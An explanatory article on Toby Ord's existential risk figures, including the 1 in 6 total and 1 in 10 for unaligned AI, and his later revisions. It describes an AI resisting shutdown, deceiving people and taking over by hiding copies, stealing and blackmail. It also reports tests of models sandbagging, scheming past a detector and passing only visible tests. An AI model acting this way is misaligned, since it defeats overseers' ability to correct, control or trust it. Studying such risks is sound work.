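# Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk in The Precipice and on Making Sense #208

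## What was the conversation about, and how does the total of 1 in 6 add up?

Toby Ord is a philosopher who studies humanity's long-term future and the dangers that could cut it short. In 2020 he was a senior research fellow at Oxford University. His earlier work on global health and poverty led him to create Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge money to highly effective charities. He also helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible.

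In March 2020 Ord published *The Precipice*, a book for general readers about the hazards that could end human history or permanently ruin it. He puts a probability on each hazard and estimates the total risk at about 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. The largest risk, about 1 in 10, comes from unaligned AI, meaning an AI system whose goals conflict with human interests and that is capable of taking control of the future.

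Sam Harris hosts the podcast *Making Sense*. He has a philosophy degree from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA, and his books are mostly about religion, morality and the mind.

Ord was Harris's guest in episode 208, dated 23 June 2020. The official episode page, Sam Harris' *Existential Risk* (2020), lists the topics. Many are about moral philosophy: bias against people who are distant in space or time, the psychology of effective altruism, possible blind spots in consequentialism (the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes), population ethics, and the asymmetry between happiness and suffering. The rest are about the risks, including asteroid impacts, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, and the difference between natural and human-caused risk. AI is not listed, but the list ends with "other topics", so they may still have discussed it.

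The page does not give the 1 in 6 figure either. An official source that does is the description of a later compilation, which Making Sense (2023) released on 12 April 2023 as part of a documentary series built from the podcast's archive. According to that description, Ord goes through the potential extinction-level threats and explains why he thinks they add up to a one in six chance of the species' downfall. It does not name the episode from which his part comes. No transcript of episode 208 appears to be public, so the record of Ord's reasoning is the book and the interviews he gave to other podcasts that spring. The most detailed of these is the one that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. (That Harris is Keiran Harris, the producer.)

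### What the figure measures

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as the risk of such a catastrophe. He explained in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020) that "potential" means the set of futures humanity could still bring about. A catastrophe is existential if it permanently rules out nearly all the good ones.

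Extinction is the most obvious way this could happen. In *The Precipice*, Ord adds that civilisation might collapse and never be rebuilt by the survivors, or might continue in an inescapable dystopia. He groups these outcomes because each would leave later generations unable to repair the damage. A disaster that people can recover from falls outside the definition, however many it kills. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people and, by Ord's account, perhaps one in ten people worldwide, but civilisation did not collapse.

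The definition also dates a catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which can come well before the deaths. If an asteroid were on its way, that moment would be the last day on which a deflection mission or a food-stockpiling programme could still have worked. If warming passed a point of no return this century and civilisation failed two centuries later, the catastrophe would belong to this century. So the 1 in 6 is Ord's best guess at the chance that humanity loses its potential within the next hundred years. This is different from a 1 in 6 chance of extinction, although Wiblin described it that way when he introduced Ord's table in their interview, and the 2023 description could easily be read the same way.

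### Why the period cannot last

Ord calls the present era "the precipice," which gives his book its title. It began in the last century, when nuclear weapons first made humanity able to destroy itself, and it will end when humanity either makes itself safe or fails to. Ord draws on the astronomer Carl Sagan's view that human power had grown much faster than the wisdom to handle it. In *The Precipice*, he calls the situation "unsustainable" and expects it to be resolved one way or the other within the next few centuries.

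A risk this high is unlikely to last for many centuries, because either it comes down or a catastrophe happens. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 every century, the chance of surviving five centuries would be (5/6)<sup>5</sup>, or about 40%. For ten centuries it would be 16%, and for twenty it would be under 3%. Ord compares the precipice to the Renaissance or the Enlightenment, named periods that lasted a handful of centuries. He hopes it will end in what he calls existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low.

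Ord conceded to Wiblin and colleagues that how short the period must be depends on how high the risk is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% per century could expect the precipice to last a very long time, since the chance of surviving a hundred centuries at that rate is about 37%. The claim that this era is brief and decisive therefore depends on how high the estimates are.

### The estimates

Ord gathers his estimates in Table 6.1 of *The Precipice*. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of existential risk estimates, transcribed every row. The interview with Wiblin and colleagues independently confirms eight rows and the overall total.

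| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | **about 1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
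| "Naturally" arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | about 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 50 |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **about 1 in 6** |
| **Total existential risk** | **about 1 in 6** |

Anthropogenic means caused by human activity. Aird explains two of the rows in a companion essay, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. "Other environmental damage" includes overpopulation, loss of biodiversity, and the exhaustion of critical resources. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments.

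These numbers are credences, meaning probabilities that express how strongly a person believes something, rather than measured frequencies of existential catastrophes. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he used the table to separate his own subjective estimates from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, and that readers could follow the evidence without feeling compelled to accept his estimates. He gave numbers anyway because a phrase like "serious risk" could mean one in a million or one in ten. He warns in the caption that each figure could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 3.

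Ord gets some of his estimates by multiplying two guesses. For nuclear war, he multiplies a 5% chance of a full-scale war this century by a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential, which gives 1 in 1,000. He had expected a higher number before he did the research. For AI, he multiplies a guess about whether humanity builds something more intelligent than itself by a guess about what happens next. He had expected to be able to show that the existential risk from climate change was very small, but he could not rule out the worst cases with much confidence. His estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones because of intent. A natural pathogen evolves to spread, and killing its host usually gets in the way of that, whereas a weapons programme or a cult could design a pathogen to kill as many people as possible.

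### Why natural risk is low

Ord puts the total existential risk from natural hazards at 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from supervolcanoes. He estimates the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in the next century at about 1 in 200, but humans have survived such eruptions before. The chance of a strike by an asteroid ten kilometres across is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. For the coming century it is at most a hundredth of that, because surveys appear to have found all the asteroids of that size near the Earth's orbit, and none is on course to hit.

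Such a list can miss hazards, but Ord's more general argument covers even those nobody has thought of. It relies only on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural causes carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99<sup>2000</sup>, or about 2 in a billion. Unless humanity has been extremely lucky, the true risk is much lower. At 0.1% per century, the chance of surviving is about 14%, and at 0.01% it is 82%. Humanity's survival is therefore strong evidence against a natural risk of 1% per century, but only weak evidence against one of 0.1%.

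Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worked this out formally in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). They assume a constant extinction rate μ per year, so the probability of surviving t years is e<sup>−μt</sup>, and ask which rates are compatible with humanity having survived 200,000 years. An annual risk of 1 in 14,000 would give roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so they conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower. An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 would give a one-in-ten chance, and they judge that the true rate is probably below that too. Per century, the two bounds are about 1 in 140 and 1 in 870.

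Neither bound is as low as the 1 in 10,000 in the table. Getting close requires counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, which lowers the weaker bound to about 1 in 8,700 per century. Ord also gives a typical species lifespan of a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which suggests a similar risk.

An obvious objection to this argument is that only survivors can make it, so any species that asks the question will find an unbroken record of survival, however dangerous its past. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors model this problem in four ways and find that the distortion is small in most of them. If extinction typically struck within a thousand years, the few lineages that survived long enough to do science would be those that developed it unusually fast, so a history of 200,000 years would still be surprising. The argument fails if science must always take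 a fixed span of nearly 200,000 years to develop, with no chance of an earlier start, but they consider this implausible. Ord was more cautious with Wiblin and colleagues, acknowledging that some theories of how observers should reason about their own existence would cause problems for parts of the book.

This argument does not carry over to new technologies, because it works only if the risk today is no higher than it was over the period of the track record, and new hazards have hardly any track record. Humanity had lived with nuclear weapons for 75 years when the book came out. If the risk had been 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving those 75 years would have been about 87%, so having survived them is very weak evidence that the risk is lower. AI more capable than humans did not yet exist in 2020, so it had no track record at all. Ord concludes only that we lack one reason for confidence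 that the human-made risks are low. The case that they are high has to rest on other arguments.

Pandemics don't fit neatly into either group. Humans have always had diseases, but air travel now spreads them between continents in a day, while medicine and quarantine help contain them. Because the risk may have risen, Ord does not count even "naturally" arising pandemics as a natural risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* also notes, as Ord acknowledges, that the survival record is more direct evidence about extinction than about a permanent collapse or dystopia.

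### Adding up the total

The rows do not simply sum to the total, because humanity has to survive every hazard and a century in which two of them strike is still only one lost century. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through is the product of the chances of getting through each one. AI contributes a factor of 9/10. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks contribute 29/30 each, other anthropogenic risks 49/50, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage 999/1,000 each:

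0.9 × (29/30)<sup>2</sup> × 0.98 × 0.999<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.822

That leaves a risk of about 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6. Natural pandemics and the whole natural total together add less than 0.02 percentage points, so the anthropogenic and overall totals are the same in the table. Without AI, the risks come to a little under 9%.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Ord's own views give some reason to doubt it. In a passage of the book that Aird quotes, he guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other this century. A war between them could plausibly make a nuclear exchange, an engineered plague and a reckless race to build AI all more likely. When risks share causes, the disasters tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one of them is lower than the product suggests. The total would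 be just the 10% from AI if every other catastrophe happened only in futures where AI goes wrong too, and 19%, the sum of the rows, if no two ever occurred together. *A critique of the precipice*, an essay that is sceptical of the estimates themselves, praises the book's mathematics of combining risks as very solid.

So the total cannot go far above 1 in 6 unless one of the inputs does. The AI figure matters most. If the risks are independent, tripling it, which is within the margin Ord allows, raises the total to 36%, and dividing it by three lowers the total to 12%.

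In estimating the total risk at 1 in 6, Ord also assumes that humanity will respond to these risks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if humanity goes on mostly ignoring them while its power grows, his best guess is about 1 in 3. He thinks that as AI and biotechnology mature, there will be near misses and other signs that are impossible to ignore, and that governments and the public will act on them.

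Ord compares the risk to Russian roulette. *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (University of Oxford, 2020), an alumni article, notes that the cosmologist Martin Rees pointed out in 2003 that the odds in that game are 1 in 6. In Ord's version, the gun starts with two bullets, a 1 in 3 risk. He thinks humanity will probably remove one of them, and that with a serious effort it could remove nearly all of the danger. He suggested that 1 in 3 might make the better headline, since it is closer to the amount of risk that people have the power to remove. He kept 1 in 6 for the table partly because "business as usual" is hard to define, whereas an ordinary probability already includes one's best guess about how everyone will behave.

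## Why did Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10?

Ord's 1 in 10 estimate combines two guesses, which he gave to Wiblin and colleagues in March 2020 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. He thought there was about a 50% chance that humanity would create something more intelligent than itself within a hundred years. If it did, he gave humanity an 80% chance of staying in charge of its future, and so a 20% chance of losing control. Multiplying the 50% chance by the 20% chance gives 10%.

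Ord had settled on 10% well before the book came out. He gave the same number, along with about 5% for biotechnology and 1 in 6 for total existential risk, in *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*, a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill at a London conference.

Halving or doubling either guess does the same to the result:

| | 10% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control | 40% chance of losing control |
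|---|---|---|---|
| **25% chance of superhuman AI** | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| **50% chance of superhuman AI** | 5% | **10%** | 20% |
| **100% chance of superhuman AI** | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The two guesses count equally in the arithmetic, but the second has more room to rise. If superhuman AI were certain to arrive, the risk would rise only to 20%, but if we were certain to lose control of it once it arrived, the risk would rise to 50%. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a reasonable starting point for the chance of losing control might lie between 5% and 95%. With the first guess held at 50%, that gives a risk of 2.5% to 47.5%. In *The Precipice* he writes that he would "love to be pinned down" so that other people can see whether they can improve on his numbers.

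### Where the 50% came from

Ord's first degree was in computer science, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that the 50% drew partly on his own knowledge of AI. It also matched what surveys of AI experts and the public had found. He thought anyone with a wildly different number would have to justify it.

In the book, Ord relies on a survey that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. Most respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". On average, they gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061.

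The low response rate may not have distorted the results much, since respondents and non-respondents had similar careers and backgrounds. The wording of the question mattered far more. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which is almost the same question, but those forecasts did not reach 50% until 2138, 122 years after the survey. Ord mentions the discrepancy in an endnote. His hundred years end in about 2120, when the chance would be above 50% according to answers to the first wording and below 50% according to answers to the second. An even chance is a fair compromise, but such different answers suggest that the researchers did not have settled views.

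Ord warns that the survey shows what experts found plausible, not when such an AI will actually arrive. It records opinion from a time when the best-known AI systems played board games, but its results were fairly typical of the period. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported asking four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when AI would meet a less demanding standard, and the median respondent expected an even chance by 2040–2050. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 that put the even chance at 2060.

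The 2016 respondents also estimated how such an AI would turn out for humanity in the long run. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" and a 20% chance to an extremely good one. Ord found the 5% remarkable and doubted that researchers in many other fields would give their field's ultimate goal a 1 in 20 chance of ending so badly. But the question assumed that the AI would arrive, so the 5% is comparable to Ord's second guess of 20%, which is four times as high. If Ord had used 5% instead, his overall estimate would have been 2.5%, or 1 in 40.

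He also notes that 70% of the researchers agreed with the broad argument of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and textbook author, about why advanced AI might be dangerous. More exactly, they thought Russell had identified at least a moderately important problem. Grace and colleagues also found that 63% thought working on that problem was less valuable at the time than working on others in the field. The survey was good evidence that concern about AI was not a fringe position. It gave much less support to a 20% chance of disaster, so Ord needed an argument for that figure.

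### How humanity could lose control

Ord makes that argument in the book's section on AI, which the forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces in full. The Nautilus article *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020) is a shorter version.

Ord begins by arguing that humans, rather than chimpanzees or blackbirds, decide what happens on Earth because of their mental abilities, in which he includes communication and teamwork as well as reasoning. The comparison with other species supports this claim, but it is a less certain guide to machines. Human power has grown enormously over the past ten thousand years while human brains have hardly changed, so much of that power must come from accumulated knowledge and institutions. An AI could be more intelligent than any person and still lack the means to compete with humanity as a whole.

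Ord argues that if researchers built an AI that surpassed humans in almost every domain, humans would no longer be the most intelligent entities on Earth and, without a very good plan, should expect to stop being the most powerful. Besides the survey, his main evidence that anyone could build such a system was progress in games. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, went from novice to grandmaster at chess in four hours without learning from any human games. The same algorithm overtook the best human Go players within eight hours. An earlier system had learned dozens of Atari video games from only the score and the pixels on the screen. Ord was impressed that one method could master such different games. But games have a clear score and a limited set of moves, which most real tasks do not, so success at games was weak evidence of AI's ability at other tasks.

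The plan for keeping control would be to give the AI goals that match human values, which researchers call alignment. Ord explains the difficulty using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in whatever way earns the most reward, as defined by a rule called the reward function. Designers can write that rule themselves, or the system can infer it from human behaviour, for example by watching an expert fly a drone. Ord thought neither approach could capture human values, because they are too complex and subtle to write down and nobody was close to being able to infer them from behaviour. People also disagree about values and change their minds, and some developers would be more interested in winning wars or making money than in getting the values right.

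All this describes the state of research in 2020. Better research could overturn it, and Ord hoped it would. He also accepted that a flawed copy of human values could be mostly harmless in some circumstances, but he expected the flaws to matter more as systems became more capable.

The next step is a conceptual argument about a system that always takes the actions that will earn it the most reward. Whatever the reward is for, the system will usually get less of it if people switch it off or change its reward function, and more if it has more money and computing power. Even without fear or a will to live, a sufficiently intelligent system therefore has reason to resist shutdown, protect its goals, acquire resources, and hide all this until people can no longer stop it.

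Ord argues that an AI clever enough to take over the world would deceive people because it would realise that nobody wanted it to take over. He is replying to sceptics, who sometimes joke that such an AI would surely be clever enough to realise this. Researchers lacked a way to make a system correct its own goals when it noticed that they conflicted with what people wanted.

The reasoning holds for a system that maximises reward, but an advanced AI might instead settle for a good enough result, or not pursue goals at all. Ord conceded to Wiblin and colleagues that he would be much less worried if advanced AI only answered questions and nobody could or would turn it into an agent. But he added that a system that chooses its answers to score highly for accuracy is still acting to bring about certain consequences, so many of the same problems remain.

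The AI would also have to win the conflict. Ord thinks it could do so without the robots many people assume it would need, since Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained their power by using words to get others to fight for them. He describes one possible route in Nautilus. The AI hides thousands of copies of itself on computers around the world, then takes over millions more. It steals money from their owners' bank accounts, and pays or blackmails people to do what it cannot do itself. At this point it is as powerful as a large criminal organisation and much harder to eliminate. To go further, it might design new weapons, improve its own intelligence or manipulate world leaders.

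The early stages have an empirical basis, since human hackers and criminals have already done all of these things. Ord admits in the full text that the final escalation is more speculative. The dictators are also an imperfect precedent, because they took over existing armies and states, and none of them conquered the world. Their examples show that one individual can gain enormous power, but provide little evidence of how likely an AI would be to gain total power.

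Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming that AI was an extinction risk. An AI that had gone badly wrong might keep humans alive, since they could be the most interesting thing within its reach. This would still be an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently lost most of its good futures. That the loss would be permanent is a further assumption, since the AI's goals might change over time or people might eventually regain control.

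Ord also never makes clear how much the 1 in 10 covers, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out. He concentrates on an AI that seizes power, but he also mentions a gradual handover of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of AI by people. If his estimate leaves out the last two, and they are not negligible, his figure for all existential risk from AI would be higher than 1 in 10.

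### From the argument to a number

Ord reached the 20% by a single overall judgement and did not attach a probability to each of these steps, so nobody can derive the figure from them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides a similar argument into six premises and assigns a probability to each, which makes it easier to see where two people disagree. Ord's main reason for his estimate was that the people working on alignment found it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. They know the problem well, but people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose that work. Their pessimism is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from researchers picked at random.

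One reason to put the risk below 20% is that nobody would want to build a machine that was likely to destroy them, so developers would be more careful as the danger became clearer. Ord thinks this caution would work if everyone were wise and cooperative, but he expects the evidence to stay ambiguous, so that some developers put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and the ones who think it is small go ahead. Others might accept a 10% risk to everyone because they expected to collect most of the benefits. Governments could restrain companies, but governments have the same problem with each other, and Ord thinks a treaty on AI would be even harder to verify than one on biological weapons. He also points to nuclear weapons, which states built even though the danger was obvious.

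Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw no reason to assume at the outset that humans would almost certainly stay in control. A sceptic might say that the claim that they could lose control is extraordinary, so it should start with a tiny probability and Ord has to prove it. Ord compares the dispute to one between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard when they first discussed the possibility of an atomic bomb. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the bomb would work and take precautions.

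Koehler objected that if uncertainty alone were grounds for worry, people would have to worry most about whatever they understood least. Ord agreed that uncertainty was not enough. He said he would be far less concerned without the comparison to humanity's rise and the argument that a system pursuing a goal has reason to deceive people and take control.

Ord did not insist on 10%. He told Wiblin that an estimate of 2% would not be very different from his own, because it would take little evidence to move someone from one to the other. By Bayes' rule, moving from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 2% (odds of 1 to 49) takes evidence that is about five and a half times as likely if the catastrophe is not coming as if it is. He also thought that people should respond to a 2% risk in much the same way as to a 10% one.

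### Why AI ranks above engineered pandemics

Ord calls the argument about AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book" (quoted in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*). Dangerous pathogens already exist, laboratories have let them escape, and states have tried to turn them into weapons, but in 2020 no AI could do what Ord feared. He still ranked the risk from AI above the risk from pathogens, because how well established a danger is doesn't determine how large it is. A speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one, such as an asteroid impact.

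In the *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*, Ord thought that even a catastrophic pandemic would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild. MacAskill brought up Swiss bunkers and nuclear submarines on six-month tours, and Ord added uncontacted tribes and researchers in Antarctica. A pathogen's designers may intend to kill everyone, but the pathogen cannot seek out the people it misses. An AI that was trying to take control could adapt its plans to obstacles. It would not have to kill everyone to cause an existential catastrophe, since taking permanent control would be enough.

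In the book, Ord's estimate for AI is only three times his estimate for biotechnology, a difference within the margin of error he allows on each figure. Biotechnology could therefore be the greater risk even if both estimates are accurate to within that margin. In 2018, his estimate for AI was only twice his estimate for biotechnology.

Koehler noticed that the risks with the least precedent tended to have the highest estimates, and asked Ord whether one caused the other. Ord agreed that the two were strongly connected, because new technologies lack a reassuring track record. He described his estimate for AI as an average over a wide range of possible values, which better evidence might narrow considerably. He said the estimates for the largest and most uncertain risks could change the most with the least new evidence.

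## What has Ord changed in his view of AI risk since 2020?

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that more had changed with AI than with any other risk in *The Precipice*. Between 2024 and 2026, he revised his account of how AI could become dangerous and gave dates for when he expected that to happen.

### February 2024: a mixed picture

*The Precipice Revisited*, a talk Ord gave at an effective altruism conference on 4 February 2024, describes how the most advanced AI systems had changed since he wrote the book. Those systems had been game players like AlphaZero, which learned to take whatever actions would beat an opponent, however the opponent tried to stop them. Language models, which learn by predicting the next word in text that people have written, had since replaced them. Language models are not inherently agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal,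 so the scenario Ord had concentrated on in the book did not directly apply to them.

Ord expected that people would manage to turn language models into powerful agents. But they would not have to, which gave humanity new options. A company might first build an aligned AI that was not an agent and use it to make agents safer, or governments might outlaw advanced agents while keeping the other benefits of AI.

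Language models had also been trained on something like a trillion words, including novels in which people constantly judge one another. In 2020 Ord had thought nobody was close to getting human values into a machine. Now he thought the models had plenty of information about ethics and the challenge was to make them care. This removes one difficulty from the book's argument but leaves a more basic one, because the AI in that argument understood that people did not want it to take over.

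Ord also saw a reason progress might slow. AlphaZero quickly surpassed the best human players because it learned from games against itself. A model that imitates human writing improves very quickly towards the human level, but it may then level off, because nothing in the text shows it how to do better.

The bad news was that in 2023 the race between AI labs became a race between Microsoft and Google. Ord thought such companies understood the dangers less well than the labs did. The chatbot Microsoft released with its search engine, Bing, threatened revenge on a journalist for a negative story and threatened to kill an AI ethics researcher. Ord thought it was imitating a vengeful character, not really trying to get revenge. He worried more that the labs, which now depended on large companies for computing power, would find it much harder to stop if their systems became too dangerous.

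Ord counted governments' response to AI risk as good news. By the end of 2023, 28 countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI, and Britain and the United States had each set up an AI safety institute. These steps show that governments had noticed the risk, but are weaker evidence that they had reduced it.

Ord called the overall picture for AI "mixed", and said the same of pandemics. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen because the most extreme projections of emissions and warming looked less likely. In his view, nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and funding for work on arms control had collapsed. He gave no new numbers for any of these risks. He had rounded his original estimates, usually to the nearest factor of 10,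 and said none had moved that far. With rounding this coarse, an estimate could double from 10% to 20% and still be given as 1 in 10.

### November 2025: agents again, and four dangers

In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), the host of the podcast *Within Reason* reminded Ord that he had once called AI the most speculative of the major risks. Ord replied that the case was "certainly less speculative now" and pointed to a 2023 statement in which the leaders of many top AI companies put the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. The statement is evidence that well-informed people take the danger seriously, but not of how large it is. Ord also said that some bright people in the field still thought the danger overblown, that progress might stall, and that alignment might not be so hard.

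The technology had changed again. A language model that has only learned to predict text has no real aims. Developers then train it on people's ratings of its answers, which gives it a little more purpose, though Ord thought that at this stage it still planned only one reply ahead. The newest step was to reward models for solving problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Models trained this way often reason about how their work will be assessed, and some cheat. Ord gave the example of a model writing a program that passes the three tests the model can see and does nothing else.

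He thought reinforcement learning had made the models "more like agents again", which he found sad, and was also helping them exceed the human level in programming and mathematics. So two of the reassuring features he had described in 2024 had weakened in less than two years.

Evidence that AI models scheme alarmed Ord. A scheming model knows that its goal differs from the user's and deliberately deceives them. He described tests by Apollo Research, a group that worked with OpenAI, in which a model learned that doing too well on a task would prevent its release, and so did badly on purpose. He also described an experiment in which OpenAI tried to train scheming out of a model using a detector. By the end the detector found nothing, but the model was still scheming. In 2020 Ord had only a conceptual argument that a system pursuing a goal would have reason to deceive people, and these results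 support it. However, they come from artificial tests, and a model that fakes a bad result is far from being able to take over the world.

Researchers can detect some of this behaviour because current models do much of their reasoning in plain English. Ord called that an "absolute gift" and said it would have astonished him in 2020. By 2026 he was saying that a method which made the reasoning unreadable, if companies adopted it, might be the worst piece of research anyone had ever done.

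He also stressed that AI takeover was only one of about four dangers. The right-hand column below is an interpretation, because Ord did not match these dangers to the rows of his 2020 table.

| Danger | How it could happen | Closest row in the 2020 table |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | A misaligned AI deliberately disempowers humanity to pursue its own goals | Unaligned AI (1 in 10) |
| Seizure of power by people | A political leader or the head of an AI company uses AI to take control and keep it | Unclear; perhaps the dystopias in "other anthropogenic risks" (1 in 50) |
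| AI-assisted weapons | A terrorist with modest training uses an AI's scientific advice to make a biological weapon | Engineered pandemics (1 in 30) |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI systems out-compete people for income until they hold most of the money, and then most of the power | Unclear; the book mentions a gradual handover but gives it no figure |

Ord's 1 in 10 covers only the first danger. But adding the other three to his total would count some of the risk twice, because the table already lists engineered pandemics separately. The dangers also overlap in other ways. For example, an AI that could take over the world by itself could also do so on a person's orders.

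Ord did not know which of the four risks was greatest, and warned that some remedies for one would make others worse. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might keep it from terrorists but make it easier for one of those companies to seize power. He thought AI posed the most risk of any hazard at the moment, especially for this decade.

### 2026: a date, and a moratorium

Ord gave his own forecast for transformative AI in *Broad Timelines*, an essay dated 19 March 2026. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038. He gives a 10% chance that it arrives within 3 years, about a 20% chance that it arrives within 5 years, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 100 years.

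The width of that interval matters more to Ord than the median. Informed people from many fields disagree about when such AI will arrive, and anyone with a narrow forecast would have to dismiss most of them. He thinks the best short summary is that we don't know. Governments should not take this as permission to choose the date they like best. He compares them to a mayor whose experts disagree about when the local volcano will erupt. The mayor needs both an evacuation plan in case it erupts within a year and earthworks to divert the lava in case it takes longer.

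Wiblin interviewed Ord again on 2 July 2026 for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. He asked whether AI that improves itself would lead to an intelligence explosion, a huge and rapid rise in what AI can do. Ord said "No", but explained that he thought it unlikely but credible. He said AI was speeding up programming, but research also requires people to work out what to try when they don't yet know what they want, and he saw little evidence that AI could do that. Even if AI could replace every human researcher, he was unsure whether progress would accelerate or flatten out.

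Ord thought the way AI was being developed looked somewhat safer than the process people had feared 15 years earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn about AI, had imagined a program that repeatedly rewrote its own code until it became superintelligent, perhaps within a day, with no chance for anyone to intervene. Today people and AI systems work on the next model together, and people can watch what happens and correct it.

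Self-improvement could make AI more dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. Capabilities might grow faster than research on controlling them, and society would have less time to learn from weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. A misaligned model could secretly pass its goals to its successor. The leading company might also turn a one-year lead into the equivalent of a five-year lead, which would encourage others to race and could leave one group with enormous power.

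Ord favors a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. He distinguishes this from a pause, which suggests that development will resume after a set time. A moratorium would last until people decided there was a good case for lifting it, and he would want at least half the world's population to agree.

Ord expects the governments of the United States and China to become more afraid as the systems improve, provided progress is gradual enough for them to see the danger coming. This is his response to the usual objection that the two countries would never agree. He also thinks the alternative, building superintelligence first and using it to disarm the other side, would fail, because a country about to lose the value of its nuclear weapons would have a strong reason to threaten to use them before that happened.

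An agreement would need verification, which Ord thinks people have given up on too quickly. During the Cold War, the superpowers sawed bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. He suggests each country could bring a million AI chips to Geneva, test the other's, and then destroy them all or hand them to an international body. This would remove known chips without revealing how many each side had kept, so it could only be a partial answer. He accepts that a moratorium might backfire by provoking a backlash or by letting computing power build up until the moratorium ended.

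Some of his doubts about self-improvement come from mathematics. He was impressed that an AI had disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. But he said AI had not yet shown that it could choose interesting questions or invent new theories, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. He added that this might come soon. He argued that even a system that could settle any mathematical statement in a microsecond would need someone to point it at the interesting ones. By his calculation, if it worked through every possible statement, the stars would burn out before it reached the Erdős conjecture. Some mathematicians are less hopeful than Ord about their own role. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety just after winning a Fields Medal, partly because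 he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed.

### What the forecast does to the 1 in 10

As of early December 2026, Ord does not appear to have published a new figure for AI risk, or any statement about the size of the risk since the July interview. In that interview he mentioned a 1 in 100 risk of extinction, but only as a hypothetical, to show that even a risk that small would mean 80 million expected deaths.

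His forecast nevertheless bears on the first of the two guesses behind the 1 in 10, the 50% chance that humanity builds something more intelligent than itself within a century. His new interval implies a 90% chance of transformative AI within a hundred years. Ord has not combined this with his old 20% chance of losing control, but doing so gives:

0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

That is a risk of 18%, nearly double the original 10%. If the other rows of his table stayed the same and the risks were independent, the total existential risk would rise from about 1 in 6 to about 1 in 4. For the risk from AI to stay at 10%, the chance of losing control would have to fall from 1 in 5 to about 1 in 9.

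The risk would also come much sooner. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2038, combined with a 20% chance of losing control of it, gives a 10% risk. AI built in the next dozen years would then carry as much risk as Ord once assigned to AI over the whole century.

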